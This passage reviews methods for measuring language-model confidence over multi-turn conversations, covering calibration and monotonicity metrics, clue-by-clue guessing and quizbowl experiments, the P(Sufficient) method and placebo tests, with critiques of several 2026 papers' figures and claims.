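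How often ties occur depends partly on the method. Self-consistency with 20 samples can take only 21 values, whereas P(True) almost never gives the same number twice. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that many answers share the same few verbalized confidence values. They averaged over the digits the model might have written, weighted by the probability of each, which added 2.3 points to a score for how well confidence ranks answers. A similar change could affect a method's tau without any change in how the model responds to clues. On very fine scales, a meaningless drop from 0.9981 to 0.9979 counts as much as a drop from 0.9 to 0.2.

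Leaving ties out of the denominator turns tau into Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which would give the five confidences above a score of 1. It would also give a score of 1 to a conversation that stayed at 0.90 for nine turns and reached 0.91 at the tenth. Counting only falls in confidence is even more lenient, because a model that always reports 0.95 would have none. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore have some reason to penalise ties, since useful information should usually change the model's confidence, but the penalty doesn't match the property as they state it.

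To see how much the information moved a model, a researcher has to measure the changes themselves. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this for scientific claims that are either supported or not, with up to 16 pieces of evidence. It uses the odds *p*/(1−*p*) and expresses each change in *decibans*:

$$10\log_{10}\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}$$

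A rise in confidence from 0.50 to 0.60 is 1.8 decibans, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 is 10.4, although the two rises are nearly equal in probability. If the confidence is in the true outcome, a positive running total means that the evidence has moved the model towards the truth. For an ideal Bayesian, the total is the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability under the true outcome to its probability under the false one.

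As the paper notes, a large total can still come from overreaction, so accuracy needs to be checked too. The total also suits only fixed-answer confidence, because when the answer switches from Bandung to Bogor, the change in odds compares two different claims. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing the change in confidence with the change in the model's success rate.

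### Groups, lengths and missing turns

Like ordinary ECE, the three calibration scores depend on how the researcher forms the groups. In the three city games, InfoECE is 0.18 with two groups of levels but only 0.02 with one, because the model's overconfidence in the first half and underconfidence in the second nearly cancel when combined. Zhang, Yang and colleagues allow groups of equal width or equal size but don't report how many they used.

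Dividing the answers into more groups can reveal more calibration errors, but it also produces false ones because each group contains fewer answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.5 for every answer in a group. With ten independent answers, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.12 by chance alone. With 100 answers, it is about 0.04. ECE@T is especially prone to these false errors because it divides the answers by turn and then by confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues also report smECE, a variant that smooths over neighbouring confidences and so depends less on where the group boundaries fall.

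Turns are hard to compare when conversations differ in length. ECE@4 might measure calibration at the last turn of a short conversation and in the middle of a long one. InfoECE instead compares turns by level, their position as a fraction of the conversation's length, so final turns are compared with each other. But turns at the same level can provide different amounts of information. The first clue in one four-turn game might be "it's in Asia" and in another "it's the capital of Japan", but both would have level 0.25.

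Length also affects how much each conversation counts. InfoECE and ECE@D count answers, so a game with eight turns has four times the influence of a game with two. Tau gives every conversation equal weight, even though a two-turn conversation can only score −1, 0 or 1. In the 20 Questions games of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, which average about eight turns, random confidences would give a single game's tau a standard deviation of about 0.29. The average over 226 such games would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so it is fairly stable even though individual scores are noisy. It can still hide large differences between games, since an average of 0.5 might come from three quarters of games scoring 1 and one quarter scoring −1.

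When some conversations end early, measurements at later turns cover only a selected subset. Zhang, Li and colleagues pushed back on a model's answers for up to five turns but stopped as soon as the answer changed, because they reasoned that later turns would no longer concern the same belief. ECE@1 and ECE@2 therefore cover all the conversations, but ECE@3 covers only those in which the model had kept its answer at turn 2.

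Dropout of this kind can make calibration appear to change when it has not. For example, a dataset might contain 100 conversations, half on easy questions with an accuracy of 0.9 and half on hard ones with an accuracy of 0.3, and the model might always report a confidence of 0.6. At turn 1 its overall accuracy is 0.6, so ECE@1 is 0. If all the hard conversations have ended by turn 3, accuracy among the rest is 0.9 and ECE@3 is 0.3, even though no answers or confidences have changed in the remaining conversations. Recomputing the earlier scores on only the conversations that reach turn 3 corrects for this. For those 50 conversations, ECE@1 is also 0.3.

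Pooling also overstates the sample size because answers from one conversation aren't independent, especially when the same answer is repeated. To compute an error bar for ECE@D, researchers should resample whole conversations rather than single answers.

### CoherenceBench and the effect of supplying a fact

A different kind of test ignores accuracy and looks for confidences that contradict one another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a set of such tests, called CoherenceBench in the conference abstract. One test checks whether a model's confidences in all possible answers to a question add up to 1. None of the tests follows a conversation from turn to turn, but one comes close by comparing a model's confidence with and without a helpful fact.

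Matta and colleagues call the property *entailment monotonicity*. They take a two-step question, such as "Where was the director of this film born?", and then ask only the second step with the first already solved, as in "Where was Jones born?" Since the second version is easier, they require confidence to be at least as high as on the original question. They record how often it is lower and by how much, whereas tau does not measure the size of the drop.

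The paper's main experiment used Qwen 30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, and measured confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers. Confidence was lower on the easier question 31.0% of the time. The rate was only 4.9% for verbalized confidence and a true-or-false probe like P(True), but this was because almost all of those confidences were close to 1 for both questions, which left little room for a drop, and not because the model reasoned better. Confidences this close to 1 would also rarely fall during a conversation.

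Smaller tests on five other models gave rates from 14% for Llama 3.2 3B to 40% for Llama 3 8B. The standard errors imply that only 14 to 40 questions counted for each model, which is too few to rank the models.

Not every such drop violates the laws of probability, although Matta and colleagues treat them all as violations. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Smith directed the film and certain that Smith was born in Leeds. It should be at least 90% confident in "Leeds". If the easier question then names Jones as the director, and the model doesn't know where Jones was born, its confidence should fall, just as it should when a clue eliminates the leading city. A drop is a violation when the supplied fact agrees with what the model already assumed, so the 31.0% probably mixes real contradictions with sensible corrections. Separating them would require checking the model's answer to the first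 step.

### Which scores to combine

No single score detects every failure, so a useful evaluation needs several. Two other scores, the Brier score and *AUROC*, help catch failures that the rest miss. AUROC is a ranking score that gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

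| Failure | Scores that can miss it | Scores that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers get low confidence and wrong answers get high confidence | InfoECE, tau | ECE@T, Brier score, AUROC |
| Confidence is too low at one turn and too high at another | ECE@D | ECE@T, InfoECE |
| Every answer at a turn gets the same confidence | InfoECE, ECE@T, tau | AUROC at each turn |
| Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't | Tau | ECE@T, InfoECE |
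| Confidence rises far too little | Tau | ECE@T, InfoECE |
| Confidence jumps up and down without good reason | InfoECE, ECE@T | Tau, size of falls |

The last failure can occur even with perfect calibration. At each turn, a model could randomly report either a well-informed estimate or the average accuracy for that turn. Both are calibrated, so the mixture is too, but confidence in a single conversation might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and return to 0.9 for no reason. Tau or the size of the falls would show the problem. The researcher should then separate falls in which the answer changed, which are often justified, from falls in which it stayed the same.

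A method's Brier score at each turn should be judged by how far it falls below *a*(1−*a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy at that turn. A model gets this baseline score by giving every answer a confidence equal to *a*. The baseline is 0.25 when accuracy is 0.5 and 0.09 when it is 0.9, so the Brier score can improve greatly over a conversation just because the answers become easier to get right.

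AUROC is misleading if it is computed over pooled turns. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.1 at the first turn and 0.9 at the second, and its reported confidence in every answer equals the accuracy for that turn. AUROC is 0.5 within each turn, because all the answers in a turn have the same confidence. Over both turns it is 0.90, because most right answers come from the second turn and most wrong ones from the first.

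## Experiments that reveal clues one at a time

The main test of calibration and monotonicity is a January 2026 experiment by Zhang, Yang and colleagues. They gave four language models the same conversations, in which every turn added a clue, and scored each answer with five confidence methods. None was both well calibrated and reliably monotone across all the models and tasks. A new method, P(Sufficient), came closest, but it involves asking the model about something other than the chance that its answer is right.

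### Two guessing games

In half of the datasets, the opening question has many plausible answers and the clues narrow them down. The researchers built two such games. In *20Q*, the secret is a thing and each clue is a yes-or-no question with its answer. In *GUESS*, the secret is a city and the questions are open-ended. In one 20Q game, the first clues are that the thing is human-made, usually found indoors, common in living rooms and larger than a book. The answer is a television, but a sofa would fit these clues just as well.

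The obvious way to produce such games is to have one language model ask questions and another answer them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues decided against this because a questioner that doesn't know the secret may waste turns on irrelevant or misleading questions, and then confidence has no reason to rise. They used a procedure called *Hinter-Guesser* instead:

1. The researchers give the secret to one language model, the Hinter.
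2. The Hinter supplies a clue that should help without giving the answer away.
3. The Guesser, which doesn't know the secret, makes its best guess and states whether other answers still fit the clues.
4. If the guess is wrong or other answers still fit, the Hinter supplies another clue.
5. The game ends when the guess is right and the Guesser judges that nothing else fits.
6. The researchers throw away the games that never get that far.

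The Guesser also judges whether other answers are still possible, which keeps a lucky guess from ending the game. If it names the television after the fourth clue above, the game should continue until the clues rule out the sofa.

The procedure produced 1,848 turns about 226 things in 20Q, or roughly eight clues per game, and 1,625 turns about 223 cities in GUESS, or roughly seven per game. The tested models then go through the finished games and guess at every turn.

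### Two sets of quiz questions

The other half of the experiment uses hard questions that have one definite answer from the start. They come from *quizbowl*, a competition in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues, hardest first, and a team can interrupt, or "buzz", as soon as it thinks it knows the answer. The answer to one question, for example, is the surname Coltrane. The clues start with an arrangement of Stravinsky's *The Firebird* and end with the harpist Alice and her husband, the saxophonist who recorded *Giant Steps*.

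The older dataset, TrickMe, comes from *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), for which 115 quizbowl enthusiasts wrote 1,213 questions to fool the question-answering systems of the time. While writing, they could see a system's top five guesses and which words had led to them. In one example, the system recognised the composer Brahms from the name of Karl Ferdinand Pohl, an archivist. When the writer replaced the name with a description of Pohl's job, the system guessed Chopin. The questions weren't harder for people, who answered 89.7% of a sample correctly, compared with 84.2% of ordinary questions. But a system that had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions lost to a comparable team 300–30 on the new ones.

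TrickMe has since become much easier for language models. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) report in *GRACE* that GPT-4 reaches 80% accuracy after only 60% of the clues. They created a harder dataset in the same format, with 243 questions and 1,236 sentences of clues. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence, and tried to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence. Every sentence points to a single answer, so someone with enough knowledge could answer after the first.

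Sung and colleagues also encouraged clues that made GPT-3.5 confidently wrong. A model is likely to look more overconfident on such questions than on ordinary ones. Its confidence in its current answer may also rightly fall when a later clue shows that an earlier one was misleading.

### The models and P(Sufficient)

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested four open-weight models from 2024, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. At each turn, the model answered once, and the researchers scored that answer with every method, so differences between methods can't come from differences between answers. The methods were verbalized confidence with and without step-by-step reasoning, self-consistency, P(True) and P(Sufficient).

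For P(Sufficient), the researcher shows the model the clues and its answer, say Chiang Mai, and asks "does that information sufficiently entail that the correct answer is exactly" Chiang Mai. The model is told to choose A if the information is sufficient, or B if it is insufficient, allows alternatives or contradicts the answer. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to A. P(True) has the same two-option format.

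The researchers proposed the new wording because P(True) does not mention rival answers. Chiang Mai fits the first four clues of the city game, so a model that only checks its answer against those clues will find nothing wrong with it. Under the new wording, it also matters that dozens of other cities fit. The researchers wanted confidence to stay low when many answers fit the clues, even if the guess happens to be right.

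### Results for the current answer

The table shows the results for the two larger models. The first number in each cell is InfoECE, where 0 is best, and the second is Kendall's tau, where 1 is best.

| Model and method | 20Q | GUESS | GRACE | TrickMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** (accuracy) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Verbalized, immediate | 0.60 / 0.18 | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
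| Verbalized, with reasoning | 0.58 / 0.34 | 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.96* / 0.61 | 0.81* / 0.57 |
| Self-consistency | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.57 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.38 |
| P(True) | 0.68 / 0.41 | 0.80 / 0.03 | 0.37 / 0.59 | 0.36 / 0.64 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.13 / 0.48 | 0.05 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.67 | 0.23 / 0.71 |
| **Qwen2.5 72B** (accuracy) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Verbalized, immediate | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.73 | 0.42 / 0.71 |
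| Verbalized, with reasoning | 0.51 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.79 | 0.46 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.70 |
| Self-consistency | 0.46 / 0.29 | 0.69 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.37 / 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.64 | 0.33 / 0.69 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.46 / 0.67 | 0.28 / 0.84 | 0.33 / 0.66 | 0.32 / 0.71 |

*Probably errors in the paper, since values this high are hard to reconcile with accuracy near one half.

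P(Sufficient) gives the best result, with an InfoECE of 0.053 and a tau of 0.815 for Llama 3.1 70B on GUESS. Self-consistency has a tau of only 0.026 on the same answers, so it shows almost no upward trend as the clues accumulate. This is because self-consistency can start at its maximum. If the model names Tokyo in all 20 samples after the first clue, the score is already 1 and can't rise.

The paper gives conflicting figures for this best result. Its appendix gives Llama 3.1 70B an InfoECE of 0.35 on GUESS and 0.40 on 20Q, where the main table has 0.05 and 0.13. For the 8B model, the appendix has 0.04 and 0.07, where the main table has 0.35 and 0.41. Someone probably swapped the two models' labels. The main table is more likely to be right, because elsewhere the paper reports an average P(Sufficient) of 0.35 for the 70B model on 20Q, almost the same as its accuracy of 0.34. With averages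 that close, an InfoECE of 0.40 would require large overconfidence and underconfidence that happened to cancel out.

In the 16 comparisons across four models and four datasets, P(Sufficient) has the lowest InfoECE in nine, self-consistency in five and P(True) in two. Self-consistency does best on the quiz questions, where it is better calibrated than P(Sufficient) in five of eight comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on GRACE, for example, self-consistency has an InfoECE of 0.11 and P(Sufficient) has one of 0.24.

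P(Sufficient) also has the highest tau in eight of the 16 comparisons, but seven of those eight are for Llama models. For the Qwen models, one of the two verbalized methods has the highest tau in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe these cases as exceptions, but with only two model families, it would be as fair to say that the best method for monotonicity depends on the family. Verbalized confidence from Qwen2.5 72B rises quite consistently but is badly calibrated, with an InfoECE of at least 0.42 on every dataset.

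Larger size helped monotonicity more than calibration. On GUESS, the tau of P(Sufficient) is 0.51 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.84 for the 72B version, but InfoECE is slightly worse for the larger model, at 0.28 compared with 0.27. The larger Llama model is much better than the smaller one on both measures.

### Low numbers have an advantage

Much of P(Sufficient)'s success in the guessing games comes from its low confidence scores. For one set of Llama 3.1 70B's answers on GUESS, it averages 0.14, while every other method averages above 0.5. The model's accuracy on GUESS is 0.19, so low scores give a method a large advantage in calibration.

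A method that always reports a confidence of zero is a useful baseline. Its InfoECE is the accuracy averaged over the level groups, which should be close to the model's overall accuracy. On GUESS, that would be about 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.16 for Qwen2.5 72B. The lowest InfoECE among the five real methods is 0.35, 0.27 and 0.28 for these models. Always reporting zero would also beat all five methods for both Qwen models on 20Q, so it would do better than the best-calibrated method in five of the eight guessing-game comparisons, despite ignoring the conversation.

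P(Sufficient) still has some value, since a constant zero would have a tau of 0. For Llama 3.1 70B, it also has a lower calibration error than the constant, at 0.05 versus about 0.19 on GUESS and 0.13 versus about 0.34 on 20Q. Elsewhere, though, the best-calibrated method is often just the least overconfident one.

### Results for the true answer

The researchers also measured each model's confidence in the true answer, which in theory should rise more consistently. Tau is higher for the true answer in 74 of the 80 comparisons (five methods, four models and four datasets). P(Sufficient) reaches 0.94 for Qwen2.5 72B on GUESS.

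Self-consistency gains the most in the guessing games, where its tau rises from 0.03 to 0.63 for Llama 3.1 70B on GUESS. The share of samples that name Bogor probably starts at or near zero and grows as the clues rule out other answers, even while the share that names the current top answer goes up and down.

All six exceptions to the improvement involve verbalized confidence, although the paper describes the improvement as applying to all methods. The worst is Llama 3.1 70B on GUESS, where the tau of immediate verbalized confidence drops from 0.17 for the current answer to −0.11 for the true one. The model's stated confidence in the right city therefore tended to go down as the clues increasingly pointed to it.

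Zhang, Yang and colleagues take the general improvement as a sign that models can partly recognise when the clues fit the right answer. But for every method except self-consistency, the researcher has to put the true answer in the prompt, and checking whether Bogor fits six clues is much easier than thinking of Bogor. The high values therefore show that a model can rate a candidate it is given, but are weaker evidence of how it would behave when it has to find the candidate itself.

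### Sufficiency is not correctness

Zhang, Yang and colleagues credit P(Sufficient) with "robustly tracking evidence accumulation" in the published version of their paper. Even if it does, its correct value differs from the probability that the answer is correct.

Suppose eight cities are equally likely after the first clue, and later clues leave four, two and then one. The best possible guesser picks one of the remaining cities after each clue.

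| Cities left | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess is right | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Are the clues sufficient? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

A perfect judge of sufficiency reports 0 as long as the clues allow more than one city. If each turn has its own level group, the judge's InfoECE is the average of the differences, 0.22. Its tau is 0.5, because only the three pairs of turns that include the last turn are concordant, out of six. Reporting the true probabilities gives an InfoECE of 0 and a tau of 1. A model that answers the sufficiency question perfectly therefore fails the test of confidence on both calibration and monotonicity.

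On GUESS, InfoECE can't show whether the tested models behaved like this judge. Llama 3.1 70B gave about 302 right answers in 1,625 turns, and 223 of those turns were the last in their game. If the model was right on every last turn, only 79 right answers came earlier, which is 5% of all turns. A judge that reported a confidence of 1 on the last turn and 0 before it would then have an InfoECE of about 0.05, the same as the model's actual score, and would look almost perfectly calibrated because so few early guesses are right.

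Tau does separate the two. In a game with seven clues, the judge's tau would be 6/21, or 0.29, whereas the model's average is 0.82. So the model's P(Sufficient) rises gradually, starting long before the clues identify a single city. The 20Q results agree: by the same calculation, the judge's InfoECE would be about 0.22, and the model does better, at 0.13. P(Sufficient) seems to work as a confidence score for this model because the model does not answer the question literally.

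That could be a problem for stronger models. A model that reliably noticed every remaining alternative would report confidences closer to 0, 0, 0, 1, and its calibration would get worse as it got better at judging whether the clues were sufficient. Whether this happens is an open empirical question, but the metrics can't reward both calibration and good judgement of sufficiency at once.

The two targets coincide for the quiz questions. Each sentence in GRACE identifies one answer, so a fully informed judge would call the clues sufficient for every right answer and insufficient for every wrong one. Its confidence would be 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, which is perfect on any measure of calibration. But the judge would need to use all its knowledge of the world, and the prompt limits the model to the information "provided above". Under a strict reading, a sentence about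 Stravinsky arrangements doesn't entail "Coltrane" unless the reader already knows who made them.

The choice depends on how the confidence score will be used. If an assistant can freely keep asking questions, "not sufficient yet" may be the more useful signal. But for a user who has to choose now between two remaining cities, a confidence of 0 in the assistant's guess would be seriously misleading, because the guess has an even chance of being right.

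To test the two targets separately, researchers need games in which they know the true probability at each turn. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) includes small games of this kind, with yes-or-no questions about cities and films. Because the list of candidates is finite, researchers can calculate the remaining uncertainty exactly after each answer. The paper uses the games to check a measure of how informative a conversation is, not to test confidence, but the same design would show whether a model's confidence follows 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 1.

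### How people compare

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared models only with an ideal, but Sung and colleagues also compared them with people. They held 93 quizbowl matches with 17 human teams and the models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B. A team buzzes when it is confident enough to risk a penalty, so the timing of its buzzes shows its confidence without anyone stating a number. After each clue, the researchers computed a model's confidence from its token probabilities and had it buzz once this passed a threshold. They set the threshold using records of human play on older questions.

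GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers considerably more often than the human teams. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this. The bottom three quarters of the human players had a better balance of right to wrong buzzes than the top models, even though they were less accurate for most of the question. One player said the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it.

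To separate confidence from knowledge, Sung and colleagues asked fifteen players to guess after every clue and note whether they would buzz. On most questions, players who guessed right would buzz more than half the time, while the models' rate stayed below 45%. As more clues appeared, players with right answers became more likely to buzz, and models with right answers less likely. The researchers conclude that further clues strengthen people's confidence but not models'.

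This seems to conflict with the tau values on GRACE, which are positive for every method and model that Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested. The two studies tested different models and measured different things. Tau follows the same conversation from turn to turn, while Sung and colleagues compared right answers at different points and stopped counting a question once the player or model had buzzed. Questions that a model is sure of therefore drop out early, and the later figures come from questions on which it has so far been hesitant. Its confidence could rise in every conversation while the average among the remaining ones falls. But people's early buzzes remove questions in the same way, and their figures still went up, so the difference between people and models needs further explanation.

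Sung and colleagues also introduced a score, CalScore, that counts a model's errors more heavily when people don't yet know the answer. For one question it is

$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\big(E_t[(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t]\big)$$

where *c*ₜ is the model's confidence after clue *t*, *g*ₜ is 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, *h*ₜ is the fraction of human buzzes up to that clue that were correct, and *r* rescales the average to lie between 0 and 1. Lower is better. The weighting makes sense for a system that advises people, who can't easily catch a confident mistake about something they don't know.

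But CalScore can reward overconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of *c* contributes 0.7*c* − 0.3*c* = 0.4*c* on average, before the weighting, so a model scores highest by reporting 1 even though the calibrated value is 0.7. The score therefore mixes calibration with accuracy and decisiveness. Ordinary ECE is easier to interpret. On GRACE, its values for verbalized confidence are 0.22 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for GPT-4, 0.39 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B.

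Researchers still use quizbowl to test decisions about when to commit to an answer. In *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini gives an answer and a confidence as each clue arrives, and is instructed not to commit based on generic clues. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes tournaments between mixed teams of people and AI agents. One agent adjusts its confidence according to how complete the question is. Its confidence will therefore tend to rise whatever the clues contain, so a high tau would reveal little about how it weighs evidence. Another agent reports zero confidence unless several models give exactly the same answer.

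### Limits of the design

The guessing games are more favourable to monotonicity than real conversations, partly by design. To test whether confidence rises with information, researchers have to make sure the model receives information. But each design choice that ensures this also limits what we can conclude from the results.

Keeping only the solved games makes the models look more accurate than they would be in live use, where nobody knows partway through which conversations will end well. Suppose the model's guess at turn 5 is right in 40 of 100 games. If the researcher discards 20 of the other games because they never reach a solution, accuracy at turn 5 becomes 40 out of 80, or 0.50. A confidence of 0.40, which was correct for the original 100 games, now looks too low by 0.10. Most of the methods were already overconfident on the solved games, so their overconfidence would probably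 be worse with the failures included.

When a game ends also depends on the Guesser's judgment. The Guesser may decide that only one city fits when several do, or that the clues are sufficient when another model can't solve them. Qwen2.5 7B was right in 12.9% of the GUESS turns, or about 210 times. Since there are 223 games, it must have been wrong at the last turn in at least 13 of them, even though the Guesser had found those clues sufficient.

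The Hinter knows the secret and tries to help. The quiz writers also knew the answers, but they chose the early clues to mislead a machine rather than help it. Unlike both, real users usually don't know the answer. They may mention irrelevant or mistaken details, and they may describe a software fault or a medical symptom in whatever order the details come to mind.

The tested models also never choose a question, although Zhang, Yang and colleagues see deciding when to ask one as a main use of confidence. A model that has to obtain information itself may not accumulate it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested newer models on tasks of this kind at four levels of difficulty. In one of its two settings, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.96 at the easiest level to 0.77 at the hardest, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 0.83 to 0.36. At the hardest level, GPT-5 used 3.4 turns on average and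 Gemini only 1.2, so Gemini often seems to have answered before it had the information it needed, a failure that fixed dialogues can't reveal.

### Would newer models do better?

The four tested models were well behind the frontier by the time the paper appeared, and nobody seems to have rerun the full experiment on a 2026 model. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), the closest follow-up, cites the experiment but mostly uses models of the same generation. On Qwen2.5 7B, verbalized confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy didn't. Sequence likelihood often rose on the same turns, and P(True) usually barely moved. This supports the finding that different ways of measuring confidence can show different trends in the same conversation, but it isn't evidence about newer systems.

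A few related experiments suggest that some of the failures are specific to older or smaller models. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) gave models visual-reasoning problems in which they gather evidence in steps, and asked them along the way for the probability of each possible answer. On one dataset, Qwen2.5 7B's confidence was already above 0.7 after the first piece of evidence in 46% of its attempts, compared with 13% for Qwen3.5 122B. The older model was also more confident on average in its wrong answers (0.93) than in its right ones (0.89). The newer model gathered more evidence before committing to an answer, and the probability it gave to the correct answer rose more steadily. It is also about 17 times larger, so the comparison can't show whether size or newer training made the difference.

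The gap is even wider in *DERELAB* (2026), which uses logic problems where some updates are irrelevant to the conclusion. After such an update, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer 36% of the time, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B. A model that changes its answer for no reason will also have erratic current-answer confidence, so we may not be able to infer much about GPT-5.1 from the low tau values for Llama 3.1 8B. Calibration is harder to predict. Among the four models in the main experiment, larger models usually ordered their confidences better, but their confidence values were often about as inaccurate as those of smaller models.

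## Experiments that separate information from conversation length

When researchers reveal clues one at a time, each clue also makes the conversation longer. If a model's confidence rises over eight turns, the cause may be the clues or just the greater amount of text before its answer. Kendall's tau would be the same in either case. Researchers can separate the two effects by lengthening a conversation without adding information, or by giving the same information in a single message.

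### Replacing a clue with an empty exchange

In their two guessing games, 20Q and GUESS, Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured confidence before a clue, after the real clue, and after a *placebo*, a question and answer that took the clue's place and lengthened the conversation but gave no useful information. They wrote 30 placebos for GUESS, the city game, such as asking whether the city has roads and answering yes. They wrote 26 for 20Q, some true of anything ("Does it have at least one property?") and others unrelated to the secret ("Do triangles have three sides?").

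An ideal reasoner would ignore a placebo. Every city has roads, so the answer "yes" has a probability of 1 whichever city is the secret one. Bayes' rule then multiplies every city's probability by 1, which leaves it unchanged.

The change in confidence after the placebo shows the effect of an extra turn. The placebo and real-clue conversations have the same number of turns, so the difference in confidence between them shows the effect of the information. The table averages the published changes over the four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B). One point is 0.01 of confidence.

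| Method | 20Q, after placebo | 20Q, after real clue | GUESS, after placebo | GUESS, after real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, immediate | −1.9 | +2.6 | −0.1 | +2.4 |
| Verbalized, with reasoning | −0.7 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +5.7 |
| Self-consistency | +0.8 | +1.7 | −1.8 | +9.8 |
| P(True) | −3.9 | +0.5 | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| P(Sufficient) | −3.9 | +12.5 | −10.7 | +3.6 |

Five methods, four models and two games give 40 comparisons for real clues and 40 for placebos. Confidence changed significantly in 27 of the real-clue comparisons and 18 of the placebo comparisons. These counts are hard to interpret because they combine rises and falls. The placebo count is also far higher than the two or so expected by chance if placebos had no effect.

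Comparing the real clue directly with the placebo is more informative. Confidence was higher after the real clue in 35 of the 40 comparisons, so the models responded to information. After a placebo, confidence fell in 26 comparisons and rose in 14, so an extra turn doesn't generally make these models more confident. But the test added only one exchange, and small effects could build up over a long conversation.

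Confidence rises with conversation length most clearly in P(True) on GUESS. A placebo raised P(True) by 11.75 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 14.61 for Qwen2.5 72B. A real clue raised it by 9.69 points for the Llama model, less than the placebo, and by 29.27 for the Qwen model, twice as much as the placebo. The other two models showed no such rise, and on 20Q a placebo lowered Qwen2.5 7B's P(True) by 12.93 points. Because the effect depends on the model and the game, subtracting a fixed amount per turn can't correct for it.

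### Should confidence fall after a placebo?

P(Sufficient) fell after a placebo in seven of eight comparisons. For Llama 3.1 70B on GUESS, it fell from 0.143 to 0.030 after a placebo but rose to 0.276 after a real clue. Zhang, Yang and colleagues regard the drop after a placebo as a strength. They write that the method is "actively penalizing uninformative turns" and conclude that it tracks evidence rather than the number of turns.

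The fall in confidence is better described as an error. An empty exchange removes no information, so by the researchers' second property, confidence should stay level. They also state that the placebo should cause a negligible change. The special wording of P(Sufficient) doesn't justify the fall, because a true statement can't make the existing clues less sufficient. Learning that Bogor has roads doesn't change whether the earlier clues establish that the city is Bogor.

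The falls also account for much of the method's apparent ability to tell real clues from placebos. On GUESS, P(Sufficient) was on average 14.3 points higher after a real clue than after a placebo, the largest difference of any method, but 10.7 of those points come from the fall after the placebo and only 3.6 from the rise after the clue. Self-consistency was closer to what the researchers wanted, because 9.8 points of its 11.6-point difference came from the rise. P(Sufficient) did much better on 20Q, where it rose by 12.5 points after a real clue and fell by 3.9 after a placebo.

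For Qwen2.5 72B, P(Sufficient) did not separate real clues from placebos. On GUESS, a real clue lowered it from 0.650 to 0.520, and a placebo lowered it to 0.532. On 20Q, the values after a clue and a placebo were within two points of each other. The claim in the paper's abstract that the method distinguishes evidence from "conversational filler" therefore holds for only three of the four models. The fall after the real clue isn't necessarily a mistake, since the clue may have eliminated the model's previous answer. The fall may also have improved calibration, because the model was right in only 16% of GUESS turns. Neither possibility explains the nearly equal fall after a placebo.

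The falls in confidence may be justified, because in ordinary conversation a helpful partner's choice of a vague hint is itself evidence. Someone who knows the secret and can only offer "it has roads" may be thinking of a place with few distinctive features, which should lower confidence in Tokyo. In Bayesian terms, the placebo is then more likely for some cities than for others, so confidence should change.

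The change would have to be very large, however. For a single answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid m)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid m)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(m \mid \text{right})}{P(m \mid \text{wrong})}$$

where *m* is the placebo. A fall from 0.143 to 0.030 requires *m* to be about 5.4 times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. The format of the games makes this hard to believe. In the prompts, the questions appear as the assistant's and only the answers as the user's, so a pointless question reflects badly on the assistant and reveals nothing about what the user would have chosen to mention. The methods also disagree about the direction. The same placebos on GUESS lowered P(Sufficient) for Qwen2.5 72B by 11.80 points and raised P(True) by 14.61. If the placebo were evidence against the model's answer, both should have fallen.

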